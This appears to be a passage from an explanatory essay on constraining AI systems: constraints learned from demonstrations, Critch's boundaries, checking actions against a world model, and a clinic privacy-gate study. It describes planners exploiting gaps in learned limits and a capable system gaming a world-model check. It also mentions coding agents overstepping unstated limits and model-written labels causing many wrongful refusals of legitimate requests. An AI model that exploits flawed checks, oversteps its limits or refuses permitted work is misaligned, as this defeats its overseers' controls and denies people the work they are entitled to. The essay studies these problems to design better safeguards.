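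### Planning against a learned limit

Errors in a learned limit matter more when a planner searches for the best route, because a wider search is more likely to find them. Suppose that a wall has 20 shortcuts through it, all forbidden, and that a learned map marks each one correctly with 95 percent probability, independently of the others. A robot that picks one shortcut at random has a 5 percent chance of picking one wrongly marked as open. A planner that checks all 20 has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. With 200 shortcuts, it is almost certain to find one.

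*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns hidden limits from only an expert's safe demonstrations. The method first learns how the system moves, then makes small random changes to the expert's actions in simulation and keeps the variations that earn more reward. An expert who was doing as well as possible would have chosen these variations if they were allowed, so they probably break a hidden limit, and the method learns to mark them as forbidden.

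The researchers then had a planner find routes through four simulated mazes, using either the true map of forbidden areas or a learned one. ICSDICE, an older method, also trains on recordings that may include violations. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Maze | Time in forbidden areas: true map | New method | ICSDICE | Reward: true map | New method | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% | −58.2 | −55.6 | −45.8 |
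| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% | −70.2 | −68.5 | −63.4 |
| Disk | 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% | −48.5 | −48.3 | −47.1 |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% | −68.3 | −62.4 | −56.4 |

In every maze, the learned maps led to more violations and higher rewards than the true map, as we would expect if the planner used gaps in the maps as shortcuts. But the experiment didn't include routes chosen without optimisation, so we can't tell how many of the errors the planner would have run into anyway. The results also varied a lot between runs, and even with the true map the controller sometimes cut across corners.

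Better maps of the forbidden areas help reduce violations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new method's forbidden areas overlapped the true ones by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, and its violations were much lower. On the Disk maze, the planner still spent 8 percent of its time in the forbidden area despite an overlap of 0.82.

A learned limit can also be wrong for a different machine. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods recover the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set where failure happens and depends on the machine's dynamics. A car heading towards a wall at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, so a driver who never hits the wall is also never within 40 m of it at that speed. Safe demonstrations therefore can't distinguish a rule against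 hitting the wall from a rule against being that close at that speed.

A truck that brakes half as hard needs 80 m. If the program learns the limit from trucks, a car must stay twice as far from the wall as it needs to. If it learns the limit from cars, a simple check would approve a truck at 50 m, which is too close to stop. Qadri and colleagues consider planners that know how the new machine moves. Such a planner would avoid the crash but could still be too cautious. In their simulations, the forbidden set learned from a less agile vehicle resembled the larger set they had calculated for it, which supports the theory.

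In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) found that a learned reward carries over to new dynamics and constraints only if the learning algorithm has identified it up to a constant. They also found that safety constraints can make rewards harder to identify.

Some newer methods don't try to recover the limit itself. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) estimates how safe a state is, including states that no demonstrator visited. This handles unfamiliar situations more directly, but the estimates for unvisited states have to be based on other information.

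### What people can write down

The main argument for learning limits is that nobody can list them all. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. People wouldn't mention the plates when asking a friend for toast, so they may forget to mention them to a robot. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) similarly calls it impractical for a user to program every constraint a robot might need.

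The experiments with coding agents support this premise, because agents overstepped much more often when nobody had stated the limit. But stated limits worked well in the cases people had foreseen. The plates example may therefore be better evidence for writing the rule "don't break things" by hand than for learning it from demonstrations of making toast.

Written rules also go out of date. Scobee and Sastry's obstacle test shows how data can help. The researchers first learned how people crossed the empty floor, and later walks revealed an obstacle that nobody had reported to the program. But learned limits go out of date too unless people keep providing new demonstrations, and a change in a place nobody visits will go unnoticed.

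A limit can also be partly written by hand and partly learned. If a person specifies its form, such as "don't go further left than some point", the program has to find only one number. Zhang and colleagues tried this on four simulated machines with one demonstration each. The estimate was almost exact on three of them. For example, the estimated limit for one robot was −2.98, and the true value was −3.

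On the fourth, a four-legged robot, the estimate was −2.05 when the true value was again −3, so the robot would have stayed almost a full unit further from the edge than necessary. ICSDICE estimated −3.99 for the same robot, which would have let it go about a unit too far. The two errors are about the same size, but only the second is dangerous. A designer who knows which direction is safe can add a margin, which is much harder to do for a limit stored in a neural network with no obvious safe direction.

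### Finding boundaries instead of forbidden actions

Critch's account of boundaries would replace a long list of forbidden actions with one general rule against affecting a living system except through its own boundary and decision-making. Unlike a constraint learned from demonstrations, this rule wouldn't depend on whether any demonstrator had been tempted to break it. But an AI system can follow the rule only if it can tell where each boundary is, and *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines boundaries without giving a procedure for finding them in data.

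The definition offers a partial test. Critch describes an organism by a decision rule that predicts the organism's next internal and active states from only its present internal, sensory and active states. If such a rule predicts perfectly, nothing is leaking in from outside. A poor prediction, however, may mean either that the boundary leaks or that the researcher has a poor model of the organism. Critch's variables also describe the world in full detail, but a real detector has only a few measurements, and unmeasured variables can make a boundary appear to leak.

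Chris Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests causal discovery but gives little support for it. Lakin asked a member of the research group behind "Discovering Agents" whether its methods could find agents in the real world, and remembered the answer as roughly "yeah possibly". When a commenter mentioned modelling a grasshopper by its physiological properties, Lakin asked how an AI system would locate those properties. The methods covered earlier don't yet solve this problem, because Unsupervised Agent Discovery works only in simulations and moving agents remain difficult.

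Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, argues that boundaries don't necessarily depend on preferences. If so, a program could find a boundary without asking anyone what they want. In his computer example, though, a process may read a file only if it has the privilege to do so, and encryption can enforce this. The boundary there is reliable because somebody specified and built it, so nobody has to discover it.

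Even a correctly located blanket may be too weak a limit. Lakin defines a boundary violation as influence that bypasses a person's blanket. A fraudulent message wouldn't count as a violation, because it arrives through the eyes like any other message. A commenter on his post objected that knowing an attacker can only get in through the expected channels isn't much help. Critch's requirement to respect the person's decision rule is stricter, but it has the same problem with a lie as with the robbery at knifepoint.

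David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, plans to check an AI system's proposed actions against an explicit model of the world. He calls this plan the Open Agency Architecture, and Lakin reports that he hopes to use boundaries in it. People could then inspect both the limit and the predictions used to check it. But the world model can also be wrong. If a capable system searches for plans that pass the check, it could exploit a false prediction just as it could exploit a gap in a learned map. Zhang and colleagues list a version of this problem among their method's limitations, since their simulated variations depend on a learned model of motion that may be inaccurate away from the demonstrations.

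### People write the rule, a model sorts the cases

Another option is for people to write the rule and for a model to decide which cases it covers. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, tested this for an assistant that retrieves documents in a clinic. A simple program, which they call a gate, stands between the language model and the files. When a nurse asks for a patient's chart, the gate checks three things:

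- She is acting in her medical role.
- Nurses are on the chart's list of permitted roles.
- She is assigned to that patient, if the chart is sensitive.

The model receives the chart only if she passes all three checks, so it can't disclose a record she isn't allowed to see. The gate doesn't use the wording of her request, so rephrasing it can't change the result.

The researchers wrote labels for 105 invented documents and checked every request that 24 people could make, 2,520 in all. The gate made the right decision every time. This shows only that the program works as intended, because the same labels defined the right answers.

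Six language models, in seven configurations, then wrote the labels. They chose the correct sensitivity level for 78 to 86 percent of documents, but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23 to 80 percent. With these labels, the gate wrongly released 9 to 64 documents and wrongly refused 26 to 100 requests. GPT-5.4's labels led to the fewest wrong releases, but also to 100 wrong refusals, which were 39 percent of all legitimate requests.

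Thornton and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a document's content largely determines how sensitive it is but not who should see it. That is plausible, and restoring the human-written list of roles undid every wrong release. However, one person wrote all the reference labels, so some of the low agreement may reflect choices another administrator would have made differently.

The sensitivity result is also less impressive than it looks. The models were told each document's type, and 19 of the 21 types had a single sensitivity level. A hand-written table of levels by type would have been right for at least 90 of the 105 documents, or 86 percent, which is as good as the best model. The collection also used only nine lists of roles, so writing them by hand wasn't much work. Models would be more useful in an archive without reliable document types, which this study didn't test.

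When the same model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed, depending on the model. This inconsistency doesn't depend on whether the reference labels were right. A majority vote of the five attempts didn't help Claude Sonnet 5, which wrongly released 66 documents that way, compared with 46 to 64 in single attempts.

Without the gate, models also did poorly on real cases. On 214 situations from court cases under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, the most accurate configuration was right 87.8 percent of the time, but it would have allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

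Thornton and colleagues recommend having a model draft the descriptive parts of each label, an accountable person approve the list of roles, and the gate enforce the result, but they haven't tested this combination.

### Asking when unsure

A system could also learn a limit and ask a person when it isn't sure the limit is right. In the room with the dog, a robot could ask before entering any square that no demonstrator had entered, and so learn about the dog from one question. Kim and colleagues describe a more cautious method that treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe, and object that it can't adapt well to new tasks. Asking avoids that problem in a room of nine squares, but in a realistic environment nearly every situation differs in some way from the demonstrations. A robot that asked about every difference would ask too often to be useful, so it needs a measure of which differences matter.

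Zhang and colleagues mention methods that account for uncertainty to reduce violations, but say these still need new data from the environment, which can be risky to collect. None of this work tests whether a learned limit becomes safe when a person handles the uncertain cases. The closest evidence comes from the software agents that consulted their users. They overstepped less often, though perhaps only because their limits were easier to notice.

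The repeated labels in the Privacy Conductor study allow a rough test of asking a person whenever a model's five attempts lead to different decisions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the clinic would ask 115 questions. Of these, 66 would concern documents that the written policy withholds, so most would be useful.

With GPT-5.4, the clinic would ask 40 questions, all about requests that the policy allows. The model's nine wrong releases would still happen, because it made the same mistake in all five attempts. Preventing them would require a different trigger, such as a written list of records that always need a person's approval.
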